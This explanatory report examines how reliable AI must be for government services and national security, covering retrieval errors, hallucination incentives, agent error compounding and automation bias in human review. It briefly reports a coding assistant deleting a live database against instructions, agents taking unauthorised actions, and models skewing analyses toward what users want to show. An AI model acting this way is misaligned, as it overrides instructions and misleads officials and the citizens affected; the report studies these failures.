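# Reliability requirements for AI in government services and national security

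## What it means for a government to rely on AI

A reliability requirement for an AI system is a limit on how often and how badly the system may fail in a specific use, together with evidence that it stays within that limit. Aviation and nuclear regulators have long set such limits. Public bodies now use AI to answer citizens' questions, help decide cases, draft intelligence reports and support military decisions. In any of these uses, a wrong output can seriously harm people who had no part in choosing the system.

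Relying on a system means acting on its output without redoing the work behind it. Governments did this long before they had computers. *ai and expertise*, an essay by a counterintelligence analyst writing under the pen name Martin, describes intelligence as a form of delegation, in which decision-makers leave observation and interpretation to a service that can go where they cannot. A minister who reads a report on another country's missiles has not seen the missiles. She trusts the report partly because she knows something about the people behind it, such as what they specialise in and when they tend to overreach, and because she can ask them how they know. An AI system offers few of those cues, so trust in it has to rest more on measurement.

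### The systems in question

"AI" covers more than chatbots. Many government systems are scoring tools. Developers fit a program to past cases, and the program then gives each new case a number or a label, such as a fraud risk. MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks* (2026) explains that American official documents have recently begun to use "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general. The phrase in a federal memo may therefore mean only ordinary software of this kind.

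A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and calculates which fragment of a word is likely to come next. It adds a fragment to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Developers fit the program to an enormous body of writing, then adjust it with examples and ratings of good answers. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok all run on language models. The basic procedure does not include looking up facts. The program also usually picks among the likely fragments partly by chance, so the same question can produce different answers.

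Public bodies often add a search step. The software searches a set of documents for passages that match the question and gives them to the model with the question, and the model composes its answer from them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation. The public chatbots GOV.UK Chat in Britain and America.gov in the United States draw their answers from official sources. Staff Sgt. Star, a chatbot for US Army recruiters, also draws on a curated set of approved Army processes and system guidance, according to MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy*.

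Reliability depends a good deal on what is in the document set. On GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform for its own staff, the Gemini model checks its results against stored Google search results, and BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that some service members worry about what those web pages might introduce. Even with a perfect document set, the model writes the sentences itself, so it can leave out an exception or merge two separate rules.

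An agent is a model that takes actions through software tools over many steps. The model outputs an action, such as running a search or changing a record. The surrounding software carries it out and returns the result, which the model uses to produce the next action. According to MeriTalk, Capt. Ryan Hetrick, who leads the Pentagon's GenAI Task Force, told a conference that one agent his team built with the 101st Airborne Division cut a cyber workflow from 100 hours to 15. That figure comes from the agent's own builder and doesn't measure how often the agent makes mistakes.

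Civil services are moving in the same direction. America.gov now answers questions, but Engadget's *There's now an official US government AI chatbot* describes plans for it to handle passport applications and Medicare enrolment next year. Cummings (2026) writes in *GOV.UK app* that the British team is exploring agents that would help people complete tasks. This change matters for reliability because a wrong action may take effect before anyone has the chance to question it, as a reader could question a wrong answer. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) cite an example in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, in which a coding assistant from the software company Replit deleted a live database despite instructions forbidding it.

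### How much governments use it now

The best public figures on government use of AI are American. In April 2026 the White House budget office listed 3,611 AI uses at 56 federal agencies, up from 1,757 a year earlier, according to GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026). Agencies had deployed or piloted only 1,818 of them, according to Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026). The same month, the CIA disclosed its first intelligence report written without human involvement (Semafor, *CIA creates first intelligence report written without humans*, 2026). In September a senior Pentagon official said that 1.7 million of the department's 3 million personnel had used GenAI.mil, about half a million of them nearly every day (Harper, *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’*, 2026). A day later, Graham's *GenAI.mil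 saw more than 2 million users in one week* (2026) reported another official's figure of more than 2 million users in a single week, which is hard to reconcile with 1.7 million in total. The civilian count is also uncertain. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) puts the year's growth at 69%, while the official figures imply 105%, and attributes some of the growth since 2023 to clearer reporting rules.

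### Accuracy and reliability

Accuracy is the share of outputs that are correct on a given set of test cases. Suppose a benefits office tries two systems on the same 1,000 questions and each gets 900 right, making both 90% accurate. System A gets all 100 questions about income earned abroad wrong, while System B's 100 errors follow no pattern.

An office that knows System A gets foreign-income questions wrong can eliminate the errors by sending those 100 questions to its staff and letting the other 900 answers go out. No such rule exists for System B, so staff would have to check all 1,000 answers to find its 100 errors, losing much of the saving. A claimant who asks System B five questions has only a 59% chance (0.9⁵) of getting five correct answers, while a claimant with no foreign income gets five correct answers from System A every time.

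System A also has disadvantages. If nobody has noticed the pattern, its errors all harm the same group of people, and asking again will not help them. Its accuracy also depends on who is asking. If foreign-income questions rise to 30% of the total at tax time, System A's accuracy falls to 70% without any change to the software, while System B's stays at 90%. On yes-or-no questions, running each question three times and taking the majority answer would raise System B's accuracy to about 97% if its errors are independent from one run to the next, but it would not help System A. Real systems make some errors that cluster on certain kinds of questions and others that vary from run to run.

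Reliability is broader than accuracy. It is the degree to which a system performs its task correctly, consistently and predictably in real use, with failures of limited severity. Severity matters because accuracy gives every error the same weight, so a misspelt street name counts as much as a wrong appeal deadline.

Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton arrived at a similar account by surveying aviation, nuclear power, car manufacture and process control. They then tested 15 AI models on two sets of tasks and found that recent gains in capability had brought only small gains in reliability. If that holds outside their tests, an agency can't infer from a supplier's rising accuracy scores that the product has become safe to depend on. Their study covers ordinary variation and accidental faults but not deliberate attacks, which a defence ministry or a fraud office would have to test for separately.

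### Some terms for errors and doubt

A detection system can make two kinds of error. It can raise a false alarm, as when a fraud detector flags an honest claimant, or it can miss something, as when a document scanner at a border passes a forged passport. Many such systems give each case a score, and officials choose the threshold above which a case is flagged. Lowering the threshold catches more fraud but also flags more honest people, so reducing one error rate usually raises the other unless the system itself improves.

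A single accuracy figure can be misleading because it depends heavily on the base rate, which is how common the target is among the cases examined. If 10 claims in 1,000 are fraudulent, a detector that never flags a claim is 99% accurate but misses every fraud.

A tool is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is correct. If a tool that reads handwritten forms gives 80% confidence for each of 500 dates of birth, about 400 of those dates should be correct. An office can use a well-calibrated tool's confidence scores to decide what to check, for instance by having a clerk retype every field below 95%. If the tool is badly calibrated, the same rule will have the clerk retyping the wrong fields.

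Consistency means that a system gives the same result each time it does the same task. A housing application processed twice on identical facts, for example, should land in the same priority band both times. People treated differently on the same facts have a grievance even if the average decision is sound. But consistency doesn't prove correctness, since System A makes the same error every time it handles foreign income.

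A system abstains when it declines to answer and refers the case to a person or a source. For example, GOV.UK Chat's designers built it to avoid giving direct financial or legal advice when a question depends on someone's personal circumstances, according to Which?'s *Government launches AI chatbot*. Each referral creates work for somebody. A system that referred every case would never make an error but would be useless, so an accuracy figure for a system that can abstain means little without the share of cases it referred.

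### Who depends on the output

Of all the people who depend on an AI system, the official who uses it is best placed to judge its answers. A recruiter who asks the Army's chatbot, Staff Sgt. Star, which waiver an applicant needs can check the answer in the manual or with a station commander. She also sees many answers over a year and may learn where the tool is weak. But MeriTalk reports that the Army built the chatbot to fill gaps in recruiters' training and to spare senior staff from answering their questions, so recruiters will often ask about the things they are least able to check.

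A member of the public who asks a government chatbot a question has less to judge the answer by. She knows a machine is answering, and she may have a link to the official page, but she probably asks because she doesn't know the rule. She may ask only once, and if the answer is wrong, she may find out months later from a penalty notice.

Government reliance on AI also affects the people officials use the system on, such as a claimant given a fraud score, a traveller whose face a camera matches, or an applicant being assessed by a recruiter. They never see the output and may not know that the system exists. Public registers of these systems are incomplete. The American register exempts all uses by the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, and it lets other agencies leave out their national security uses, as GovExec notes. The Justice Department says it withheld some information from its entries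 because of legal restrictions on sharing, according to FedAgent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*. Law enforcement accounts for 62% of the uses the department has deployed.

Definitions can also leave some uses of AI unflagged. Until 2025, American agencies had to flag systems affecting rights or safety that "control or significantly influence" an outcome. Now they flag "high-impact" systems, those that serve as "the principal basis" for an outcome. Brookings matched more than 1,000 uses across the two years and found that 175 flagged systems kept their status and 32 lost it. Nine of the 32 were law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, and the 32 include tools that sort threats at FBI field offices. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency's reason was that the tool is not the principal basis for a decision. That may be accurate, but a tool that moves someone's name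 to the top of a pile still affects that person, even though a human agent decides what to do next.

### From a hope to a requirement

Official documents often call for reliable AI in terms too vague to rule out any product. The *AI Guide for Government*, published by the General Services Administration, the US agency that handles much federal purchasing, is typical. It urges organisations to prioritise "consistent, verifiable results based on high-quality data", along with security and privacy. By contrast, Rabanser and colleagues cite the American aviation regulator's target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. An engineer can design to that number, and an inspector can determine whether an aircraft meets it.

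Four things turn the hope into a requirement: a named use, a limit on failures, stated conditions, and evidence. In an invented example, the benefits office uses AI to answer claimants' questions about child benefit from the published guidance. No more than 1 in 100 answers may be wrong about entitlement, and no more than 1 in 1,000 may be such that they would cause someone to miss a deadline. The system must stay within these limits on questions as claimants type them, including spelling mistakes, and on guidance that changed last week. To test this, experienced staff mark the answers to a random sample of real questions without knowing which answers came from the AI, and they repeat the test with a fresh sample after every change of model.

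If any one of the four is missing, the others stop working. The limit needs a named use because no single error rate suits everything a platform does. People use GenAI.mil to write memos and draft award packages, and the same platform can reportedly analyse drone footage. Without stated conditions, a supplier can meet the limit on simple test questions. System A, for example, would pass easily on a sample that happened to contain no foreign income.

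Evidence seems to be what agencies supply least often. American rules require them to provide information on testing, impact assessment, monitoring and appeals for high-impact uses of AI, yet Brookings found that more than 85% of the high-impact uses in use in 2025 lacked some of the required information about how the agency manages the risks. When information about testing is missing, outsiders, including the people officials use the system on, can't tell whether the agency tested it, even if it did.

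Army Cyber Command's oversight of its new AI agents almost amounts to a reliability requirement. MeriTalk reports that, according to the commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, staff watch the agents daily, retrain them where needed, and decide task by task what each may do alone, though for now a human stays involved in all of the work. The command has thus named a use for the agents and is gathering evidence on how they perform. A requirement would also set in advance the error rate at which an agent may work unsupervised on a given task, and the rate at which it loses that permission.

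## How a language model comes to give a wrong answer

To limit failures, an agency has to know what causes them. An invented benefits scheme, for example, stops paying for a child at 18. Payments continue if the child is still in full-time education and the parent sends in a school certificate within 30 days of the birthday. Until last April the limit was 60 days. A mother asks the scheme's chatbot, "my son just turned 18 but hes still at school, do i need to do anything". The right answer is that she must send the certificate within 30 days of his birthday.

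### One question from input to output

The chatbot searches the scheme's documents for matching passages, and a language model writes the answer from them. The chatbot may misread the question, because the mother hasn't named the benefit and "do anything" could refer to her payments, her tax or a student grant for her son. Unless the designers have made the chatbot ask a follow-up question, the model produces whatever continuation its training makes likely. Most questions about an 18th birthday are probably about payments ending, so the chatbot may answer that question instead of hers.

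A question can also contain a mistake. If the mother asked how to claim a "sixth-form supplement" that doesn't exist, the model might describe one. *PhantomBench* (2026) measured this with non-existent terms and entities. Models fabricated an answer in 33.4% of cases when asked what the thing meant, but in 16.2% when asked whether it existed. The main models tested were mostly small and old, and their rates ranged from 7.3% to 73.3%, so these rates don't apply to today's best systems. The gap between the two wordings is more useful to a public body, because people who misremember a scheme's name will rarely ask whether it exists.

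Next, the search may return the wrong passage. This kind of search software ranks passages by how closely they resemble the question, not by whether the rule applies to the person asking. The mother wrote "still at school", but the correct page may say "qualifying young person in non-advanced education" while a page about student grants uses her exact words. If the grants page ranks first, the model may write a clear and accurate summary of the wrong rule.

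The search may also find an outdated version of the right page. If the office left last year's guidance in the document set, the old page matches the question as well as the new one does, and the chatbot tells the mother she has 60 days. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) gives a similar example. A maintenance assistant retrieves a superseded procedure, the model presents it as current, and a technician acts on it. No single component appears to have failed, so separate tests of the search and the model could miss the problem.

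Even if the search finds the current page, the model might write, "Your payments will continue while your son is in full-time education." The guidance supports that sentence, but the answer omits the certificate rule, so a mother who relies on it will lose her money. Developers usually cut long documents into short passages before searching them, so the passage containing the rule may never have reached the model. Or the model may have received the rule and left it out. A short answer has to omit most of a long page, and nothing in the procedure guarantees that it will include the clause the reader most needs. Omissions are also hard to detect automatically. A program that checks each sentence of the answer against the source would find no error here.

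Finally, the passages may lack something the answer seems to need, such as where to send the certificate. The model may then fabricate a form number or an email address in the right format. Pan and colleagues cite a report that Deloitte Australia prepared for the government, which contained non-existent references and an invented court quotation, apparently generated by AI. An office can reduce the other faults by maintaining its documents and improving its search, but fabrication depends more on how developers train and score the model.

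### Why models guess

A model guesses when it gives a specific answer that has little chance of being right. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace this behaviour to two stages of development. Three of the four researchers worked at OpenAI, whose products have this fault.

In the first stage, called pretraining, developers fit the model to a very large body of text. Spelling and grammar follow patterns that the model can pick up from examples. Birthdays don't, since nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from other people's. Kalai and colleagues show that some errors must follow even if the training text contains none. They compare writing an answer with an easier job, which is sorting a half-and-half mixture of valid answers and random wrong ones. Any language model can do the sorting if one counts the answers to which it gives a high probability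 as valid. A model that sorts badly must also write badly:

error rate in writing ≥ 2 × (error rate in sorting) − (number of valid answers ÷ number of wrong answers) − δ

For a birthday, the division term is tiny because there are 364 wrong dates and only two other responses, the right date and "I don't know". The last term, δ, measures one kind of miscalibration, and pretraining tends to make it small.

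When facts follow no pattern, a pretrained model's error rate should be at least roughly the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training text. If 20% of birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least 20% of birthdays wrong. This reasoning uses Alan Turing's method of estimating how much a sample leaves unseen from the share of things that appear in it exactly once. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), published in *Nature*, mentions town meeting notes as a likely source of facts that appear only once. A model is therefore probably more reliable when recalling the national pension age than the details of one council's hardship fund.

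Fabrication is avoidable in a finished product. A program that looked up answers in a fixed database and otherwise output "I don't know" would never fabricate. Developers also train models further after the first stage, partly to remove such errors. Kalai and colleagues argue that many errors survive this training because of how the field scores its tests. Typically a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing. A guess with a 5% chance of being right therefore earns 0.05 points on average, more than "I don't know" does. Developers who choose the version with the best scores will tend to choose one that guesses. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit.

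OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The older o4-mini got 24% right and 75% wrong, and declined 1%. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22% right and 26% wrong, and declined 52%. The older model was more accurate by two percentage points, but it gave 49 more wrong answers per 100 questions. If a right answer adds a point, a wrong answer subtracts one, and declining scores zero, o4-mini scores −51 and the newer model −4, so both would have scored higher by declining every question.

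More generally, if a wrong answer loses L points, an answer with probability p of being right scores p − (1 − p)L on average. Answering is better than declining only when p is above L/(1 + L), which is 50% for a penalty of one point, 75% for three and 90% for nine. If the benefits office thinks a wrong deadline does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, its chatbot should state a deadline only when the answer is more than 90% likely to be right, and otherwise refer the mother to a person.

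In the *Nature* version, Kalai and colleagues tried a simple remedy on four leading models, using 4,326 SimpleQA questions. Each model answered twice and judged whether its answers agreed. If they didn't, the system declined to answer. The table shows the results when the models were not told how wrong answers would be scored. The shares of wrong answers come from subtracting the published scores, so they may be off by a percentage point.

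| Model | Right, without remedy | Right, with remedy | Wrong, without remedy | Wrong, with remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 61% | 28% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 42% | 44% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 36% | 47% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 34% | 30% | 20% |

The remedy removed about two-thirds of GPT-5's wrong answers, but a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it for all four models. Kalai and colleagues then wrote the scoring rule into each question, and the remedy improved every model's score at every penalty they tried. Without the remedy, the models still answered too often, and all four scored below zero at penalties of three and nine points.

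The experiment shows that accuracy scoring discourages a useful remedy, but it does not show that developers have rejected remedies for this reason. Kalai and colleagues also concede that users rarely state a confidence threshold in their questions. An agency could state one for them in the standing instructions that its software sends with each question.

### How far 2026 models have changed the picture

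Models now guess much less, at least on some tests. The company Artificial Analysis runs a test of factual recall, AA-Omniscience, that subtracts wrong answers from right ones and doesn't penalise a model for declining to answer. Scores run from −100 to 100. In November 2025 the best models scored barely above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). The top score was 33 in April 2026 and 54 in October, when *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) ranked Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first. The October edition dropped questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, so the real improvement is probably larger than these figures show.

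The most accurate model may guess more often than less accurate ones. In April GPT-5.5 led on accuracy with 57% right, but Artificial Analysis gave it a net score of only 20, which implies that it got 37% wrong and rarely declined to answer. In October Claude Fable 5.1 led with 68% right, and its net score implies 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon got about 59% right and 5% wrong. An office that gives one point for a right answer and deducts three for a wrong one would score Fable at 2 and Carbon at 44, so choosing by accuracy would leave it with the less suitable model.

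Declining to answer also has a drawback, because it leaves the user without an answer. Artificial Analysis defines the hallucination rate as wrong answers divided by all responses that weren't correct. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate in October, at 4%, compared with a best of 28% the previous November. But Argon was outside the top three on net score, which implies that it answered fewer than half the questions correctly. On a different test, *KGHaluBench* (2026) found that GPT-5 Mini and Claude Sonnet 4 declined about half the questions. It recommends that models tell users where to find reliable information when they decline. For the benefits chatbot, that might mean giving a link to the guidance and a phone number.

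Progress has been slower in some narrow areas. Models that write code sometimes name software packages that don't exist, and an attacker can publish harmful code under the invented name. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (2026) tested five recent models, several of them small or mid-sized. The best of them invented 3.63% of the packages it mentioned, almost the same rate as the best model from 2024 (3.59%).

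A buyer can now avoid much of the guessing on factual recall by choosing a model that declines to answer when it doesn't know. The percentages don't apply to a chatbot that answers from documents, which can give a wrong answer without guessing if a page is out of date.

### When the question suggests the answer

People who ask for an analysis often reveal what they hope to find. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, tested whether this changes the result. They simulated five years of prices in six departments at 50 hospitals, 18 of which merged with others, producing about 14,500 observations. Because they created the data, they knew the true answer. Mergers raised prices by 8% in cardiology, 10% in maternity and 7% in emergency care, and had no effect in the other three departments. The average rise across all six was 4.17% by the end of the period. The rises were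 gradual and obscured by seasonal swings and random noise, so a simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading. A sound analysis that averages across all departments and the whole post-merger period gives about 2%.

Allen and Peterson gave the data to fourteen models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, all of which could run code. In the neutral wording, the user wanted "to determine whether hospitals raise prices post merger". The other two wordings differed only in that the user wanted to show that hospitals raise prices, or that they do not. Allen and Peterson ran each combination of model and wording 30 times, or 15 for Google's models, which cost more. They then repeated the experiment with the hospitals relabelled as shops, for 2,160 responses in all. GPT-5.2 extracted the findings from each response without being told which model or wording had produced it. A research assistant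 checked 46 responses, and the results agreed closely.

The models that were most accurate under the neutral wording were often the least stable. Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok-4 all gave much lower estimates when the user wanted to show no price rise. The opposite wording usually raised estimates. Newer models tended to be more accurate and less stable, and the relabelled data showed a similar pattern.

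The wording sometimes affected the choice of method as well. Models should have allowed for the gradual onset of the price rises, but few did. Those that did were mostly leading models whose user wanted to show a rise, and in that situation allowing for the gradual onset also produces a bigger number. A reviewer who checked only whether the method was defensible would have no objection.

The paper's charts show the average size of these shifts. The paper does not report in how many runs the conclusion was reversed, so an agency can't use it to estimate how often a leading question would reverse a finding.

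Allen and Peterson suggest that a more capable model has a wider choice of defensible methods and responds more closely to what the user seems to want. Their results fit that explanation but don't test it. Another possible explanation is that the model treats "I want to show" almost as an instruction, and better models follow instructions better. Allen and Peterson reply that a helpful assistant could present its findings sympathetically without changing the estimates. That seems right for anyone who will rely on the estimates. But if the model is treating the phrase almost as an instruction, neutral wording would remove much of the problem.

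This working paper covers one kind of analysis on artificial data, with default settings and no human analyst. The trade-off is a pattern among fourteen models, and at least one developer, Anthropic, has since moved from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5.5. The paper gives good reason to test for the problem, but not to assume that every better model is less stable.

The test is easy to run. If a minister's office wants to know whether a scheme reduced fraud, staff can ask the model neutrally, then ask it to show that fraud fell, and then ask it to show that fraud didn't fall. Allen and Peterson recommend this kind of comparison. If the estimate changes, something other than the data is influencing it. Ordinary rewording and repeated runs can also change an answer, so an agency needs to measure that variation separately.

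### How errors accumulate over steps

An agent that handles a benefit claim may take dozens of steps, such as opening records, reading documents and calculating amounts. Suppose it takes fifty steps, each step has a 99% chance of success, and errors are independent. The chance that all fifty succeed is 0.99⁵⁰, or about 60%. To complete all fifty without error 95% of the time, the agent would need a success rate of about 99.9% on each step.

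Catching errors along the way makes a correct result much more likely. If a check after each step finds nine in ten errors and the agent corrects them, the rate of uncorrected errors falls from 1% to 0.1% per step. The chance of a correct result after fifty steps rises to about 95%, the same as if the model made a tenth as many errors. A check that finds only half the errors raises it to 78%. Simple software can do some of these checks, for example by confirming that a record number belongs to the claimant or that the amounts add up. The check has to come before any action that the office can't reverse, such as sending the claimant a letter.

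Independence is a strong assumption. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents running on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their separate success rates gives the wrong answer. This matters most when one copy of a model checks another. If 60% of errors come from weaknesses both copies share, and the checker catches none of those but 90% of the rest, it catches 36% of all errors. The chance of fifty correct steps is then about 73%, instead of the 95% it would be if the checker caught 90% of all errors.

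Clustered errors can also make the overall success rate higher than the simple calculation suggests. If an agent fails at every step on 1% of claims and handles the rest perfectly, its average success rate per step is still 99%, but it completes 99% of claims correctly instead of 60%. The 60% figure is therefore only an illustration, and an agency has to test whole tasks to learn the real rate. It should also check what the agent did during each task. Pan and colleagues cite another experiment in which longer chains of delegation between agents led to more unauthorised actions in some set-ups, even when the agents completed more tasks.

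An early error can also make later checks less useful. If the agent misreads the son's date of birth at step three, it may calculate every later deadline correctly from the wrong date. The file will then be internally consistent, so only a comparison with the original document will reveal the mistake.

### Why a fluent error carries no warning

A language model gives no error message when it produces a false statement. It adds one fragment of text after another until it finishes, and it produces complete sentences whether the content is right or wrong. A clerk who writes a faulty database query usually finds out at once, because the program stops with an error message or returns an empty table, although a valid query that searches the wrong column can also return wrong results without warning.

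Because a language model learns recurring patterns better than one-off facts, the quality of its writing doesn't show whether an answer is right. The grammar, tone and layout of official letters recur constantly in training text, so a model reproduces them well even when it gets a fact wrong. It states an invented deadline as a precise date in a well-written sentence. Among people, polish and knowledge tend to go together somewhat more. An official who isn't sure of a deadline may write vaguely or leave a gap, and a colleague can then see what to check.

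Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts, it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. Anyone who saw all three answers would distrust them, but a user normally sees only one.

Developers can flag doubtful answers using the probabilities a model assigns to them, or have the software ask the model the same question twice and compare the answers. In OpenAI's results for GPT-4 on multiple-choice questions, which Kalai and colleagues reproduce, the model's probabilities were well calibrated after pretraining and less so after further training. Asking twice won't catch an error that the model repeats, such as leaving out the school certificate every time.

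## Why human review catches only some errors

Because a wrong answer from a language model looks much like a right one, public bodies usually have a person check the output before it takes effect. An official reads a draft letter before it goes to a claimant, for example. The benefit depends on how many of the model's errors that person notices:

errors that remain = model's error rate × share of errors the reviewer misses

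Suppose a model drafts letters for a benefits office and gets 5% of them wrong, and the reviewer misses 60% of the wrong ones. In a batch of 10,000 letters, the model gets 500 wrong, the reviewer corrects 200, and the other 300 (3% of the batch) reach claimants.

The office can also work backwards from the error rate it will accept. If it allows no more than 1 wrong letter in 100 after review, a reviewer working with this model can miss no more than 20% of the errors. If its reviewers miss 60%, it needs a model that gets no more than about 1.7% of letters wrong.

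The calculation leaves out correct letters that a reviewer makes wrong. If she introduces errors into 2% of the 9,500 correct letters, she adds 190 wrong ones. The batch then goes out with 490 wrong letters, almost as many as the model produced.

### How many errors reviewers miss

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, measured how wrong suggestions affect people who give benefits advice. They recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofits in Los Angeles and gave each 45 multiple-choice questions about California's food stamp rules. A control group of 31 saw only the questions, while the other 94 also saw a chatbot's suggestion for each question. The researchers fixed these suggestions in advance so that the chatbot's accuracy ranged from 53% to 100%.

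The table shows the share of correct answers on the 35 questions that at least some caseworkers saw with a wrong suggestion.

| Questions | No suggestion | Right suggestion | Wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 75% | 85.4% | 29.7% |
| Medium | 53.9% | 79.1% | 22.2% |
| Hard | 22.4% | 67.7% | 13.2% |
| All 35 | 38% | 72.9% | 18.5% |

Caseworkers who saw a wrong suggestion from the chatbot answered incorrectly 81.5% of the time. Many would have been wrong anyway, since the control group got 62% of these questions wrong. The effect of the suggestion was clearer on the easy questions. The control group got three-quarters of them right, while caseworkers who saw a wrong suggestion got less than a third right. Only four questions were easy, so the exact size of that drop is uncertain.

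The caseworkers also rejected many correct suggestions. Those whose chatbot was right at least 96% of the time scored 76% on average, so they would have done better by copying every answer. They still did far better than the control group, which scored 49% on the full test. An agency would therefore be right to conclude that the chatbot helps if it compared these caseworkers with unaided staff, and that review does harm if it compared them with the chatbot alone.

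Trials with doctors also suggest that human review catches only some errors. *AI Consilium* (2026), which tests language models as a source of second medical opinions, summarises three randomised trials in which doctors working with a model did not clearly outperform the model alone.

The caseworkers seem to have had little idea how accurate their chatbot was. Their estimates of its accuracy were almost unrelated to its actual accuracy (correlation 0.04), and they followed it about as often when it was poor as when it was good. But the test was hard, because Gosciak and colleagues based the questions on common errors in food stamp cases and asked participants not to look anything up. The caseworkers said only about half the questions resembled their daily work. An experienced official who could consult the manual would probably miss fewer errors.

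Experienced reviewers who can see the original evidence can still miss many errors. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 40 mammograms with AI suggestions, 12 of them deliberately wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

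### Identifying aircraft with an AI adviser

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; published in a journal in 2024) reports a much larger experiment on a national security task. About 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia, had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own military or an adversary's. They had a guide to the aircraft's identifying features. After five practice rounds with feedback, each person did ten test rounds, with 10 or 7 seconds to look at a partly hidden aircraft.

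In most rounds of Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, participants gave an answer and then received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, which the instructions described as extensively tested or still in testing. Participants could then keep or change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the recommendation was right, and in some rounds they gave none.

Participants changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with a recommendation. When the adviser was an algorithm, people with the least knowledge and experience of AI changed about 20% of their answers. The rate peaked at 25% among people who knew a little more and fell to 16% among those who knew the most. People who got every practice round right changed 18% of their answers on AI advice, compared with more than 25% for those who got them all wrong. Harder rounds raised the rate by about 3.5 percentage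 points, and describing the algorithm as extensively tested raised it by about 2.

Some of this is deference to advice in general. When the adviser had been extensively tested, participants changed their answers most often when the advice came from the human analyst. They favoured the algorithm only when both advisers were still in testing.

These rates can't be used in the residual-error sum. They count every change of answer, whether the advice was right or wrong. They also include rounds where the adviser agreed with the participant, so they understate how often people deferred to the adviser when it disagreed.

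A follow-up experiment is more relevant to agencies. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy, and compared them with 702 participants from the earlier experiment who had attended university and were 25 or younger. The comparison covers the easier rounds, in which everyone could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice. After adjusting for differences such as age and practice scores, the paper estimates that cadets switched to the algorithm's wrong answer 8.3% of the time, compared with 18.2% for the comparison group.

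These rates are much lower than the caseworkers' error rate, probably largely because of the task. Participants had only two possible answers, could check the advice by looking, and had committed to an answer before seeing the advice. The measure is also narrower, because it doesn't count a missed error when someone started with the wrong answer and the algorithm agreed.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education made the cadets more careful. That is plausible, but the cadets took the test in 2025 and the public took it in 2022, and people who enter West Point may already differ from other students. Once the analysis accounted for group membership, neither knowledge of AI nor practice scores predicted who followed wrong advice.

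The cadets were no better than the public sample at accepting correct advice. In about 45% of rounds in both groups, the algorithm was right and the participant didn't switch. Kahn and colleagues treat this as distrust of algorithms, but their count seems to include people whose first answer was already right. For the public sample, it rests on 1,592 rounds, which is close to the total number of easier rounds with AI advice that the sample should have produced (702 × 5 × 4/9, or about 1,560).

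### What raises the share missed

Reviewers tend to miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made more automation bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. Improving the model can therefore make human review less effective. Suppose a new model cuts the benefits office's error rate from 5% to 1%, while the share of errors its reviewers miss rises from 60% to 90%. Uncaught errors fall from 3% of cases to 0.9%, but the office would expect 0.6% if it assumed that reviewers still missed 60% of errors.

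The evidence on time pressure is unclear. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in tissue samples, then saw an AI estimate and could revise their own. In 67 of 560 assessments, they moved their estimate across a 25% threshold to agree with the AI. They corrected a mistake in 29 of those cases and abandoned a right answer in 38, or about 7% of all assessments. Time pressure did not change that rate, but it seems to have made the errors larger. In Horowitz and Kahn's experiment, the harder rounds allowed less time and also hid more of the aircraft, so the effect of time alone is unknown.

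Reviewers cannot detect some errors without access to the sources. If a benefits chatbot's answer to a mother leaves out a required school certificate, a reviewer who sees only the draft has no reason to object unless she remembers the rule. The model is also unlikely to flag the omission. The Open Data Institute put more than 22,000 prompts about public services to language models and found that they rarely indicated that they did not know an answer, according to Computer Weekly's *Large language models provide unreliable answers about public services*.

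A reviewer also can't catch an error in a case that never reaches her. If caseworkers check only the claims that a fraud detector flags, they may clear some honest claimants, but they will miss every fraud it failed to flag.

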